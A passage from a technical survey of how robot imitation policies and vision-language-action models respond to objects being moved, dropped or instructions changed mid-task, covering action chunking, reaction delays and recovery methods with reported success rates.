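
GG-CNN recomputed its target up to 30 times a second. Diffusion policies and VLAs usually respond to new images far less often, because they execute actions in chunks.

### From camera image to movement

A policy that works in chunks repeats the same cycle:

1. The camera takes an image.
2. The network computes a chunk of actions from it, a step known as inference.
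3. The robot carries out the first few actions at a fixed control rate and discards the rest.
4. The camera takes a new image.

In asynchronous execution, the network computes the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. The worst moment for an object to move is just after the camera has taken an image. The next image comes only after the robot has carried out its quota of actions, and the response to that image takes another inference. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, derive the resulting limit:

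worst-case delay = executed steps ÷ control rate + inference time

Suppose a robot receives 10 commands a second and executes 8 of every 16 predicted actions. Those 8 actions take 0.8 s, in which an object moving at 5 cm/s travels 4 cm. A gripper that opens 7 cm around a 4 cm block has only 1.5 cm to spare on each side, so it would miss. An inference time of 0.1 s makes the delay slightly longer:

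| Actions executed per prediction | Worst-case delay | Distance travelled at 5 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 s | 1.0 cm |
| 4 | 0.5 s | 2.5 cm |
| 8 | 0.9 s | 4.5 cm |

A push can come at any point in the cycle, so with 8 executed actions the delay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 s to 0.9 s. As a result, a policy can recover from a push in one trial and fail after the same push in the next. A tester who moves objects by hand can't control when in the cycle the push comes, which is one reason to run many trials.

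In synchronous execution, the robot stops and waits during each inference. It may not react to a badly timed push until two inferences have finished, so the worst case in the example rises to 1.0 s. Switching to asynchronous execution shortens the reaction time by one inference time in the worst case and by half of one on average. Lu and colleagues measured an inference time of 80 ms for π0.5 on a fast graphics card and 303 ms on a cheaper one. Even with the fewest executed steps each card allowed, the asynchronous reaction time averaged 130 ms on the fast card and 470 ms on the cheaper one.

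Many simulators freeze the scene while the policy computes, which hides part of its reaction delay. *RAVEL* (2026) tests policies in a simulator that keeps running, so objects can move or change direction during inference.

### Why designers still use chunks

One reason policies predict actions in chunks is that their models are slow. If a robot needs a command every 20 ms and inference takes 100 ms, each prediction has to supply at least five actions. Chunks also make motion smoother because the robot switches to a new plan less often, and each switch can cause a jerk.

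Another reason to execute several actions from one prediction is that it commits the robot to one route for a while. Otherwise, a policy trained on different routes around a block may go left in one prediction and right in the next, and end up hovering between them.

*Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the trade-off with a simulated walk along a line. The demonstrator steps forward but pauses for a while in the middle. When every move worked, policies that executed ten actions per prediction copied the pauses best. The best number fell to five when 20% of forward moves failed at random, and to one when 40% failed.

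Pauses are difficult for a policy that receives only the last one or two images, because it can't tell how long the robot has been waiting. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that this lack of memory is the main reason long chunks help. They trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks with two kinds of demonstration. With human demonstrations, executing a moderate number of actions before replanning worked best. With scripted demonstrations whose actions depended only on what the policy could observe, replanning at every step was best or nearly so. When they added behavior to one of the scripts that the policy couldn't infer from its observations, such as pauses of varying length, longer execution helped again.

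Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that open-loop stretches give errors time to fade. Zeng and colleagues did find some support for Zhang and colleagues' explanation. With only 100 scripted demonstrations, executing four actions beat executing one, but the effect was small with 200 or more.

Giving a policy a longer memory can let it react sooner. On a simulated furniture-assembly task with 1,000 demonstrations, policies that received 12 to 20 past images and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached a 93.2% success rate. The best policy with two images had a similar success rate, 90.6%, but needed to execute six actions at a time, so it reacted more slowly.

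### Bidirectional decoding

Bidirectional decoding tries to keep a plan consistent while replanning at every step. The policy samples many possible chunks, 16 in the standard setting, and software picks one using two criteria:

- Backward coherence favours a chunk close to the one chosen a step earlier. For each time step that the two chunks share, the software measures the distance between their actions, then adds up the distances with less weight on later steps.
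- Forward contrast favours a chunk that resembles the policy's other samples and differs from those of a weaker policy, usually an early, half-trained version of the same network.

Liu, Hamid and colleagues tested the method on a simulated T-block task, adding random noise to the robot's actions:

| Execution | No noise | Medium noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several actions per prediction | 64.0% | 26.9% | 13.0% |
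| One action per prediction | 48.9% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| One action, with bidirectional decoding | 54.4% | 45.3% | 31.7% |

Without noise, executing actions in chunks still worked better than replanning at every step. Under strong noise, replanning that often more than doubled the success rate, and bidirectional decoding added only a little. Bidirectional decoding helped more when a real robot had to pick up a cup while someone pulled the cup along on a string. It succeeded about twice as often as any alternative, in 20 trials per method.

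### Real-time chunking

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) addresses the jerk that occurs when a new chunk of actions arrives late and doesn't fit the old one. If the old plan goes over an obstacle and the new one goes under it, switching suddenly makes the arm lurch, and averaging the two plans can steer the arm into the obstacle.

Real-time chunking treats the new chunk like a picture with a missing part. In a 16-action example, inference takes four control steps, so the robot will have carried out the first four actions by the time the new chunk is ready. The software fixes those four to the old plan. The next seven overlap with the old plan but can still change, and the weight on their old values decreases from one action to the next. The last five are new. In each round of noise removal, the software uses these weights to nudge the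 emerging chunk towards the old actions. The method needs no retraining, but it raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 ms.

Black and colleagues ran π0.5 on six real two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match. With real-time chunking, adding 100 or 200 ms of delay did not reduce how much work the robot completed in a given time, while synchronous execution slowed steadily as delay increased. Two versions that averaged overlapping chunks shook the robot hard enough to trigger its safety stop. These trials tested tolerance of slow computing, not recovery from moved objects. Real-time chunking makes the motion smoother but doesn't shorten the delay before the robot can respond. Zeng and colleagues point out that tying new actions to old ones also makes the robot less reactive.

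### Later methods under delay

*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compares real-time chunking with three successors. One trains the policy to continue from a fixed set of opening actions, which avoids real-time chunking's extra computation at run time. VLASH gives the policy the robot's calculated position at the start of the new chunk. A2C2 adds a small network that receives the latest observation at every control step and corrects the planned action.

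The comparison used the small VLA SmolVLA on the LIBERO tasks, with observations up to 20 control steps old:

| Method | Success, no delay | Success, 20-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| Plain asynchronous execution | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking built into training | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| VLASH, trained on long delays | 57–61% | 55–56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

VLASH's score is an upper limit, because this version received the robot's true future positions from recorded data. VLASH also corrects only for the robot's own motion and relies on the old image of the objects. A2C2 is more promising for mid-task perturbations, since its corrections can respond to a moved object before the next chunk arrives. But these tests didn't include objects being disturbed mid-task, so they don't show how well that works.

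*FASTER* shortens inference itself by finishing the first action after one round of noise removal and sending it to the robot while the later actions are still being denoised. For the X-VLA model on the cheaper card, this cut the average reaction time from 600 to 229 ms. However, *πR²* (2026) points out that all actions in such a chunk are still based on a single observation.

*What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these ideas with π0.5 on a real conveyor belt, where the robot had to pick out a red cube. When the robot executed ten actions per prediction, synchronous policies succeeded in 20% of trials and asynchronous ones in 60–75%. The best method, ABPolicy, joins successive chunks into a smooth curve. Real-time chunking had a longer inference time than *FASTER* but did as well, so a quick first action was not enough to do better.

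With the belt at 5 cm/s, ABPolicy's success rate rose from 13% to 93% when the control rate was raised from 20 to 30 commands a second, with 15 trials at each rate. Li, Han and colleagues attribute this to the robot finishing each chunk of commands sooner and so getting a new image sooner. But each command was a target position, so the higher rate also made the arm move faster, which may explain part of the gain.

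Another approach varies how many actions the robot executes before replanning. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replans early when the policy's sampled actions differ. On the conveyor belt, this never beat the best fixed number of actions, since the samples can be similar even when the object is about to move away. *React When You Need To* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead triggers a new prediction when the scene changes. This method averaged 95% across still and moving real-world settings, 55 points above the strongest alternative.

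### The Dynamic-Bump benchmark

In *Asynchronous Robot Policies*, Dey, Van Gool and Paudel (2026) built a simulated test that changes an object's motion partway through the task. A ball or cylinder rolls towards a robot arm, which has to grasp it among stationary distractors. At a random moment between 1.5 and 5 seconds into the run, an impulse turns the object's direction of travel by up to 100 degrees either way, unless the robot is already holding it. Fixed random seeds give each policy the same starting motion and the same planned impulse.

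Dey and colleagues compared a policy modelled on π0 with ARP, their own asynchronous design. The π0-style policy runs its vision-language model and then its action network for each prediction. In ARP, the vision-language model updates a stored summary of the task at its own slow rate, while a smaller network with its own camera input keeps producing actions from the latest images.

| Execution method | Bump in every run | Bump with 50% probability |
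|---|---|---|
| π0-style, one network after the other | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| ARP, two independent loops | 44.7% | 46.7% |

If half the runs in the second column had no bump, the π0-style policy must have succeeded in about 27% of the runs without one, and ARP in about 49%. By this rough estimate, the bump reduced the π0-style policy's success rate by more than half and ARP's by less than a tenth. ARP also seems to be much better at catching a rolling object even without a bump, so better recovery does not explain all of the 32-point gap in the first column.

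In a second test, the target jumped 5 cm sideways once the gripper was within 10 cm of it. ARP succeeded in 51.5% of runs and the π0-style policy in 9.5%. ARP's action network also has its own vision system, so the two designs differ in more than timing.

How well a policy tolerates slow updates also depends on its training. When Dey and colleagues trained ARP only with up-to-date summaries, success on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell from 81.8% to 2.0% once the vision-language model updated only every two seconds. A version trained with summaries up to 40 steps old still reached 81.8% with the same two-second updates. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) found a similar but smaller effect. Asynchronous execution alone did slightly worse than synchronous execution, and training on outdated inputs then added 3 to 7 points.

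### When looking again does not help

If an object moves once and then lies still, the robot acts on outdated information only until the worst-case delay has passed, which is 0.9 s in the earlier example. If the robot is still reaching for the wrong place three seconds after the move, slow reaction can't be the cause. The policy has received the new image and still chosen the wrong action, as Chi and colleagues' policy did when it repeated its missed grasp on the dog mat.

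Replanning more often can even make a policy perform worse. One of Li, Han and colleagues' policies had learned to begin each chunk with almost no movement. When it replanned after only a few actions, the scene had hardly changed, so it predicted the same slow start again and never got past it. It did best when it executed 15 actions before replanning, while a version with less training did best with five.

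*DREAM-Chunk* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that reacts within a chunk by choosing among actions the policy has already proposed. The policy samples several chunks, and a small model predicts what the robot should observe at each step of each chunk. At every step, the robot takes its next action from the chunk whose prediction best matches the actual observation. In a task where a person moved the target box before the robot inserted a can, success rose from 10% to 65%.

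Only part of that gain came from recovery. In nine of the 18 failures without the method, the robot failed to pick up the can, which the moved box probably didn't cause. Among the runs that reached the insertion step, success rose from 2 of 11 without the method to 13 of 20 with it.

The corrections Chen and colleagues observed were mostly small variations on the current movement. In simulation, sampling more chunks helped most when the demonstrators had practised under strong disturbances, so their recordings contained corrections to copy. Choosing faster among a policy's samples won't get an overturned bowl onto the plate if none of those samples turns the bowl upright.

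## Imitation-learned and diffusion policies when the scene is moved

A cloned policy can recover only if it produces a useful action for the disturbed scene. Diffusion policies can generate several different action sequences from the same image, so one may still work after a disturbance has spoiled another. This seems to make them well suited to recovery, and the best-known demonstration shows three recoveries. However, when later researchers counted successes over many trials, standard diffusion policies usually failed.

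### From noise to a route

Each round of noise removal in Chi and colleagues' policy follows the same formula:

aᵏ⁻¹ = α(aᵏ − γε(o, aᵏ, k) + z)

Here aᵏ is the action sequence with k rounds left, o is the observation, ε is the noise that the network predicts, and z is a little fresh noise. The numbers α and γ come from a preset schedule. The sequence moves like a ball rolling through hills, where the valleys are action sequences similar to those in the demonstrations. The predicted noise points uphill, so subtracting it moves the sequence downhill. The random starting point partly determines which valley the sequence ends up in, and the fresh noise can push it into another.

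A diffusion policy learns a distribution over actions that depends on the image. If demonstrators went around a block sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, both routes have high probability. If someone then moves the block so that the left route no longer works, the diffusion policy could still sample the right one, while a policy that had learned only the left route would have no workable alternative.

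But the formula favours whatever demonstrators did in similar scenes, whether or not it leads to success. If a grasp fails and leaves the scene looking much the same, the policy can easily sample a similar action again.

It is also unclear how much the variety of routes contributes to these policies' success. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) compared diffusion policies and their relatives with simpler policies on common behaviour-cloning benchmarks. It attributes the first group's advantage to computing actions in several supervised steps with some noise during training. A two-step policy that could not represent many routes did about as well. *MARS Policy* (2026) keeps several routes available at ambiguous decision points and behaves almost deterministically elsewhere. A disturbance may create more of these decision points, so variety could matter more in disturbance tests than on ordinary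 benchmarks.

### The disturbed T-block

Chi and colleagues compared their policy with two older kinds of cloned policy on the real T-block task. LSTM-GMM, a network with a memory of past observations, models the possible next actions as a mixture of bell curves and draws one action from the mixture. Implicit behaviour cloning trains a network to score any proposed action for a given observation, then searches for the action with the best score. It also needs examples of bad actions for training, and sampling these poorly can make training unstable.

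The robot had to push the block onto the target and then move its tool to a separate end zone. A run counted as a success if, at the end, the block covered the target at least as well as in the worst human demonstration.

| Policy (best version) | Success, undisturbed | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 95% | |
| LSTM-GMM | 20% | Stuck near the block in 8 of 20 trials |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 0% | Left the block too early in 6 of 20 trials |

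Versions of the diffusion policy with different networks scored between 15% and 80%. The researchers think the pauses they left in the training recordings contributed to the baselines getting stuck.

They showed the effect of disturbances in a separate episode, with three kinds of interference:

- A person waved a hand in front of the front camera for three seconds. The arm jittered slightly but kept pushing the block into place.
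- A person shifted the block during the last fine adjustments, and the arm pushed it back.
- A person moved the block after the arm had finished pushing and set off for the end zone. The arm turned back, corrected the block and then went on to the end zone.

Chi and colleagues show all three in one video on their project page. They give no success rate for disturbed runs and didn't disturb the baselines in this way. A policy that recovers only half the time would still pass three such tests in a row one time in eight. The video shows that their policy can recover from these disturbances, but not how often it does or whether the baselines would do worse.

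### New behaviour or familiar movements?

No demonstrator had turned back from the end zone, and Chi and colleagues suggest that the policy may be able to "synthesize novel behavior" when it receives unfamiliar observations. They saw something similar when a robot had to turn a mug upside down. The robot picked dropped mugs back up and combined several pushes to line up the handle, although nobody had demonstrated either behavior. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.

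The order of actions was new in these cases, but the individual movements may have been familiar, since demonstrators had pushed misaligned T-blocks many times. A policy that relies on recent images can respond to a misaligned block with an ordinary push, even if the arm was on its way to the end zone.

*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a diffusion policy produces new movements rather than replaying its demonstrations. The researchers trained a policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place, and then put the cup between those places. The policy almost exactly replayed one of the nearby demonstrations, whereas a policy that generalised would have blended them. It replayed recorded movements even when the researchers replaced a camera image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

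One experiment compared a diffusion policy with a lookup table that finds the most similar training image and replays the actions recorded with it. Both succeeded in every trial on the familiar cup positions. The lookup table can still react to changes, because a new image can trigger a different recording, and several short recordings in sequence can form a route that nobody demonstrated. The experiment used one task and little data, so policies trained on much larger datasets may behave differently.

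A simulated T-block test also suggests a limit. *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning* (Gao, Li and Figueroa, 2024) describes a diffusion policy trained only on runs that began with the block on the left side of the workspace. The policy succeeded in 90% of new runs from the left but only 10% from the right, and most of those few successes came from accidental movements. So "novel behavior" is a fair description if it means combining familiar movements in a new order, but the evidence for entirely new movements is weak.

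The failures Chi and colleagues report are also a reason not to generalize broadly from their results. When their mat-unrolling policy missed its first grasp, it kept repeating the failed attempt. In shirt folding, the robot succeeded in 75% of trials. Missed grasps were a main cause of failure there too, and the robot sometimes failed to stop adjusting the shirt at the end.

### Putting the object back after a grasp

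In *MoE-DP*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) counted mid-task recoveries. After the robot had grasped an object, but before it could put the object down at its destination, they returned the object to its original position, so the robot had to grasp it again. They tested a standard diffusion policy and their own modified version on six simulated tasks and three real ones, with 20 trials per condition on the real robot.

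| | Standard, clean | Standard, disturbed | Modified, clean | Modified, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 74.1% | 17.8% | 79.1% | 53.8% |
| Real robot | 90.0% | 28.0% | 93.3% | 71.0% |

When disturbed, the standard policy kept less than a third of its success rate without disturbances. In one simulated task, its success rate fell from 100% to 2%. According to Cheng and colleagues, such policies often carry on with the next movement even when the grasp has failed.

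The object was back where the run had begun, so an unfamiliar object position can't explain this. The situation was unusual because the arm was already on its way to the destination without the object. In successful demonstrations, an arm in that position would normally be holding the object, so they gave the policy little training in what to do there with an empty gripper.

The modified policy passes the encoded camera images through a router, which selects from a set of small networks called experts before the policy generates an action. Extra training terms make the router use all the experts and choose between them decisively. Different experts came to handle approaching, grasping and placing. When the object returned to the table, the router could switch back to the approaching and grasping experts. In the task where the standard policy scored 2%, the modified policy scored 98% with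 the extra training terms and 44% without them.

The size of the drop also depended on which object was moved. When the robot had to pick up two cubes in order, the standard policy's success fell from 85% to 5% if the experimenters put back the green cube, but only to 75% if they put back the red one. The simulated figures are probably somewhat optimistic for both policies, since they use each policy's best score during training.

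### Why policies stall

Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, studied policies that stop making progress. The paper defines idling as the robot's joints barely moving for longer than a set time. People often slow down just before a difficult manoeuvre, such as closing the fingers round a glass, and a cloned policy learns these tiny movements. After a tiny movement the next image looks almost the same, so the policy predicts another one and may stay stuck where a human demonstrator would eventually move on.

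On nine simulated two-armed tasks, a regression-type policy, which predicts its actions directly, idled in 84.9% of its failed runs. A diffusion policy, tested on only some of those tasks, idled in 22.3% of its failed runs. A run can idle and then fail for another reason, so these figures don't measure the share of failures that idling caused.

The researchers considered whether the idling policy might be switching rapidly between actions that cancel out or repeating one ineffective action. They found about six times less variance in its sampled actions during idling than at other times, which supports repetition. The diffusion policy usually kept moving, but it could still get stuck retrying the same strategy, much like the robot with the mat.

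Policies can also stall when their training data contains no pauses. A real three-fingered hand that had learned from pause-free simulated runs idled in 90% of its failed attempts to insert a connector. The researchers attribute this partly to differences between simulation and the real robot.

Removing small movements from the training data and replanning less often cut idling to 3.5% of failures on the simulated tasks. But this often reduced overall success, probably because precise work needs small movements. A simpler remedy was to detect idling and briefly move the arm partway back towards its starting pose. This raised success by an average of 4.4 percentage points in the simulated tasks, and by 15 to 35 points in 20-trial tests of the real hand with two connectors. The diffusion policy improved from 28 to 34 successes in 60 trials on one task, which could be due to chance.

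This small movement helps only when the policy already has a workable action from a slightly different position; it adds no new skill. It helped less in the simulated insertion tasks, where objects often ended up far from any position in the training data.

### Bringing the object back to familiar ground

Gao and colleagues deal with unfamiliar object positions by having the robot move the object back to a region that the demonstrations cover. Their method, object-centric recovery, works alongside an existing policy:

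1. Software estimates the object's position and orientation in every training image and represents them as a few points attached to the object.
2. It fits a probability map to those points, with high values where the object often appeared during training.
3. While the robot is working, the software looks up the object's current points on the map. If their average value is above a threshold, the ordinary policy stays in control.
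4. If the value is too low, the software calculates which direction would increase it fastest and plans a short movement of the object that way. The plan leaves the object still until the gripper is close enough to move it.
5. A second policy turns the planned object movement into robot actions. It learns from the same demonstrations, but with all positions measured relative to the object, so it can use a familiar push or grasp in an unfamiliar part of the table.
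6. The ordinary policy takes over again once the object reaches familiar ground.

| Task | Ordinary policy, familiar start | Ordinary policy, unfamiliar start | With recovery, unfamiliar start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated T-block | 90% | 10% | 93% |
| Simulated square nut on a peg | 87% | 0% | 80% |
| Real bottle onto a plate | 60% | 0% | 70% |

These tests changed only the initial conditions. The method rechecks the object's position as the robot works, so it could in principle respond to a mid-task change, but the results don't include one. The method also requires a model of each object and works only with rigid objects, which rules out the mat and the shirt.

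Gao and colleagues then added recordings of 100 recovery runs to the ordinary policy's training data. Without the recovery system, the retrained policy succeeded from unfamiliar starts in 80% of T-block runs and 76% of square-nut runs. It did at least as well as before from familiar starts. The original policy therefore struggled largely because it lacked suitable examples, rather than because diffusion policies cannot represent the corrections.

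Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) moved objects mid-task in *Dreaming the Unseen*. Their system predicts what the robot should observe next and stops if the real observation differs too much. Once the object is still, a pose estimator measures how far it has moved, and the arm shifts by the same amount. The diffusion policy then continues the task using predicted observations, as if the object had never moved.

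This worked in 83.3% of disturbed runs on a real robot, compared with 3.3% without the predicted observations. The comparison version could also track how far the object had moved, so the gain came from giving the policy familiar, predicted observations instead of the unfamiliar real ones. The system also succeeded in 76.7% of runs when it used only predictions after the first observation, which suggests that the tasks needed little visual correction once the robot had located everything.

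### Steering away from failed actions

A policy that keeps repeating a bad grasp needs something to change which grasp it tries, and sampling again may not be enough. If nine in ten samples lead to the same bad grasp, there is a 59% chance that five independent attempts will all repeat it.

*REACH* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses actions from a failed attempt to guide the next one. During training, its diffusion policy receives camera images and an encoded action sequence, called an action prompt. A separate error detector learns to compress and reconstruct observations from the same demonstrations. It reconstructs unfamiliar observations much less accurately than familiar ones, so a large reconstruction error suggests that something has gone wrong.

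When the error passes a threshold, the robot backs up. The actions that led to the problem become a negative prompt, which steers the new action sequence away from them during the next round of noise removal. *CCDP* (2025) had earlier avoided failed actions in a related way, and it too was trained only on successful demonstrations.

The supplement to REACH, *Explicit Recovery Behavior for Diffusion Policies*, reports modest gains on two real tasks:

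| | Standard diffusion | REACH without error detector | REACH with error detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 23% | 26% | 35% |
| Folding clothes | 28% | 31% | 38% |

Most of the improvement came with the error detector, so detecting when to back up seems to matter at least as much as the other changes. The robot also made about three times as many attempts at difficult points, and some of the gain may come from these extra attempts. In simulation, the best steering strength raised success from 68% to 75% on passing an object between two arms, and from 50% to 55% on hanging up a tool. These are overall success rates, so they don't show how often the robot recovered after an error.

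Backing up also works only if the robot can undo what happened. It can release a drawer handle and try again, but it can't put spilled sauce back in the ladle. To reduce this problem, the method rejects risky actions before the robot carries them out.

### Diffusion policies and older cloned policies under disturbance

None of these studies put a diffusion policy and either LSTM-GMM or implicit behaviour cloning through the same counted mid-task disturbances. Chi and colleagues' results of 95%, 20% and 0% are good evidence that their diffusion policy was better at the undisturbed T-block task, but they don't show that it was better at recovering. The disturbed trials by Cheng and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues compare diffusion policies with other diffusion policies.

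In the idling results, the diffusion policy stalled in a smaller share of its failures than the regression-type policy did. But the two weren't tested on the same full set of tasks, and a policy that keeps moving may only be repeating a different mistake.

Disturbing all three policies on the real T-block task wouldn't settle the matter either, because policies that succeed in 20% or 0% of undisturbed runs have success rates with little or no room to fall. A fairer test would use a task that both kinds of policy can do. The best versions of LSTM-GMM and the diffusion policy both reached 100% on Chi and colleagues' simulated task of moving a can to a bin, when trained on skilled demonstrations. Putting the can back after each policy's first grasp would show whether diffusion improves recovery as well as ordinary performance.

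## Vision-language-action models under mid-task changes

VLAs learn from far more varied images and text than ordinary diffusion policies, which might help when a scene changes, but the robot recordings in their training data still mostly show tasks going right. In tests, several well-known VLAs have performed much worse when the task was disturbed partway through, though the size of the drop varies widely from test to test.

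### What developers claim

Parada presents Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in November 2026, as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA, with gains in dexterity, reliability and safety. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) also lists faster learning. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces an online service that lets other firms adapt and run the company's latest models. The company says it checks these models across different tasks and machines with firms that deploy robots, and it shows some of this work in videos.

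Neither a general claim of reliability nor a video, such as Chi and colleagues' video of the T-block, can show how often a robot recovers. A sped-up video can also make a slow correction look quick, and one of Physical Intelligence's clips plays at double speed.

Outside researchers have run tests with counted results on models released for others to use, including Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and Xiaomi's XR-0. Gemini Robotics 2.5 and Physical Intelligence's newest models could do better or worse under the same disturbances.

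### Knocks, drops and moved objects

*Imagining Recovery* proposes a repair method called CoRe (Counterfactual Realignment), but it also tests several bare models, meaning models with no repair added. A simulated arm carries out the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long, the LIBERO group with the longest tasks, and each run contains one of four disturbances:

- Arm collision: a brief random twist on all seven joints knocks the arm off course. The software draws another twist if the first one also shifts an object by more than 15 cm or turns it by more than 20 degrees.
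- Grasp failure: the gripper opens while it is carrying the object, which falls.
- Object displacement: the target jumps 12 cm in a random direction before the gripper reaches it.
- Object tipping: a twisting force topples the target where it stands.

The disturbance comes early, midway or late (at 30%, 55% or 75%) in one stretch of the task. That stretch is the whole task for collisions, the approach for moved and tipped objects, and the time spent carrying the object for drops. Models work at different speeds, so at the same step number a fast model might already be closing its gripper while a slow one is still setting off. The researchers therefore measured each stretch separately for each model, using 20 clean runs per task. If the gripper comes within 6 cm of the target before the scheduled time, the object moves or tips at once, so the change always precedes contact.

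Each score below combines 600 runs, 200 at each of the three times:

| Model | Arm collision | Grasp failure | Object moved | Object tipped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 3.3% | 41.3% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 12.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 15.7% | 46.0% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 18.7% | 65.0% | 13.5% | 10.3% | 26.9% |
| X-VLA | 60.5% | 51.2% | 6.2% | 9.7% | 31.9% |
| π0.5 | 37.0% | 65.0% | 43.8% | 28.0% | 43.5% |
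| π0.5 with CoRe | 89.0% | 90.2% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 88.2% |

Most of the bare models coped best with a dropped object, but X-VLA was an exception. This may be because it outputs 30 target positions for the gripper at a time and carries them all out without a new image. If the arm is knocked, the next target brings it back to its planned path, but if the object moves, the remaining targets take the gripper to the wrong place.

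The study does not report success rates for these ten tasks without disturbances, so we cannot tell how much of its undisturbed performance each model retained. But π0.5 succeeded 88.2% of the time with repair, which shows that most of the tasks were within its ability. RobustVLA, a model designed to withstand several kinds of perturbation, averaged only 16.6%.

### Changing the instruction

To test changed instructions, the researchers built LangSwitch, a simulated table with coloured cubes and two bins. The robot can pick, push, pull, place or stack in the same scene, so a new instruction doesn't require a new layout. The instruction changes while the robot is partway through a skill. Some changes keep the skill but name a different cube, some ask for a different skill, and some contradict what the robot has already done, such as by asking for a different cube on top of the pyramid it has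 been building.

The changes again come at 30%, 55% or 75% of a reference time, which here is each model's own fastest clean completion of the first skill. The changes reduced the success rate from 90.6% to 18.3% for π0, from 97.8% to 35.5% for π0.5 and from 88.4% to 18.6% for GR00T.

Timing made a dramatic difference for π0.5:

| What happens to π0.5 | Early | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to pick up a different cube | 87% | 0% | 0% |
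| Told to push a different cube | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Told to stop stacking and pick up the spare cube | 98% | 0% | 99% |
| Told to place a different cube in a different bin | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all nine instruction changes | 59.6% | 19.0% | 28.0% |
| Average of the four physical disturbances | 45.6% | 41.0% | 43.8% |

The researchers think that a robot already handling one object often continues with it even when the new instruction names another. Early in the movement, the robot has not committed to an object, so a new instruction can still redirect it. The stacking result supports this, since a late change did no harm but one midway was disastrous. Perhaps the arm was usually holding a cube at the middle point but not at the early or late one. By contrast, moving or toppling an object spoils the approach however far the robot has got.

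The test design may also have made the timing of physical disturbances look less important than it is. Objects always moved or tipped before the robot touched them, and drops always happened while it was carrying them, so "early" and "late" disturbances of each kind fell within the same phase of the task. Instruction changes, by contrast, could come before or after the robot grasped a cube.

Timing also matters for physical disturbances, but the flat average combines opposite trends that largely cancel out. When the object moved late instead of early, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate dropped from 20.5% to 8.0%, presumably because the robot had less room to correct its approach. When the object fell late, the success rate rose from 54.5% to 73.0%, perhaps because the object landed nearer its destination. The strong effect of timing on instruction changes comes mainly from π0.5. GR00T's average varied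 less, from 23.9% for early changes to about 16% for the other two timings, partly because it did badly at every point.

### Paired runs on a real arm

The researchers then trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations each of picking, placing and pushing with a real arm. It succeeded in 58 of 60 clean runs. They disturbed 100 more runs and repeated each one with CoRe, using the same layout and instruction:

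| Disturbance | Bare π0.5 | With CoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Same skill, different object | 6/20 | 18/20 |
| Different skill | 1/20 | 18/20 |
| Instruction that contradicts earlier work | 1/20 | 18/20 |
| Arm collision | 9/20 | 17/20 |
| All objects rearranged | 4/20 | 19/20 |

For collisions, the software recorded the random twist and replayed it in the paired run, so both versions received the same knock. For rearrangements, the controller held the arm still while a person moved all three objects. Pausing the arm makes the comparison fairer, but it means the policy does not have to react quickly.

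Most of these runs tested changed instructions. In the runs with physical disturbances, the model succeeded in 13 of 40 without CoRe and 36 of 40 with it. Across all 100 runs without CoRe, 21 ended in a collision or emergency stop, compared with five with CoRe.

The simulation predicted one of the real results poorly. When the robot had to switch from placing an object to pushing it, bare π0.5 succeeded in 85% of simulated runs but in only one of 20 real runs.

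### Returning to a familiar state

CoRe works around the model without retraining it:

1. At each prediction, it compares the model's internal activity with activity recorded during successful runs. Three unusual readings in a row normally trigger a repair.
2. It searches the record of the current run for the latest point from which the robot can resume without losing completed work.
3. It constructs artificial camera images from that point onwards and feeds them to the same model. The model's actions move an imagined arm until it comes close to an object.
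4. It works out which displaced objects would change this imagined movement if they stayed where they are.
5. The real arm puts those objects back and moves to the last safe position in the imagined movement. The model then takes over again.

In 1,500 simulated runs in which the instruction didn't change, this process never started by mistake. On the real arm, planning took a median of 9.7 seconds and the physical repair another 8.8, so the method suits a scene that stays still while the robot plans.

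In step 5, CoRe may reverse the disturbance. If someone moves a cup, the arm can move it back, so the model never has to pick it up from its new position. In the LIBERO tests, the software wrote the old positions straight into the simulator instead of having the arm move the objects. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each success by the chance that an arm could have moved the objects, based on 900 separate grasp trials. This lowered π0.5's score from 88.2% to 81.9%. Every repair in the real-robot tests and in LangSwitch was physical.

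### Choosing a familiar image

*Back to the Familiar Future* tests a different kind of repair on "failure-injected LIBERO", a set of 480 disturbed runs across four groups of tasks. The disturbances cluster around the moment of grasping, on average about three steps before it. The model, UD-VLA, predicts an image of the near future and generates actions to bring it about. It succeeded in 91.3% of runs on the standard tasks.

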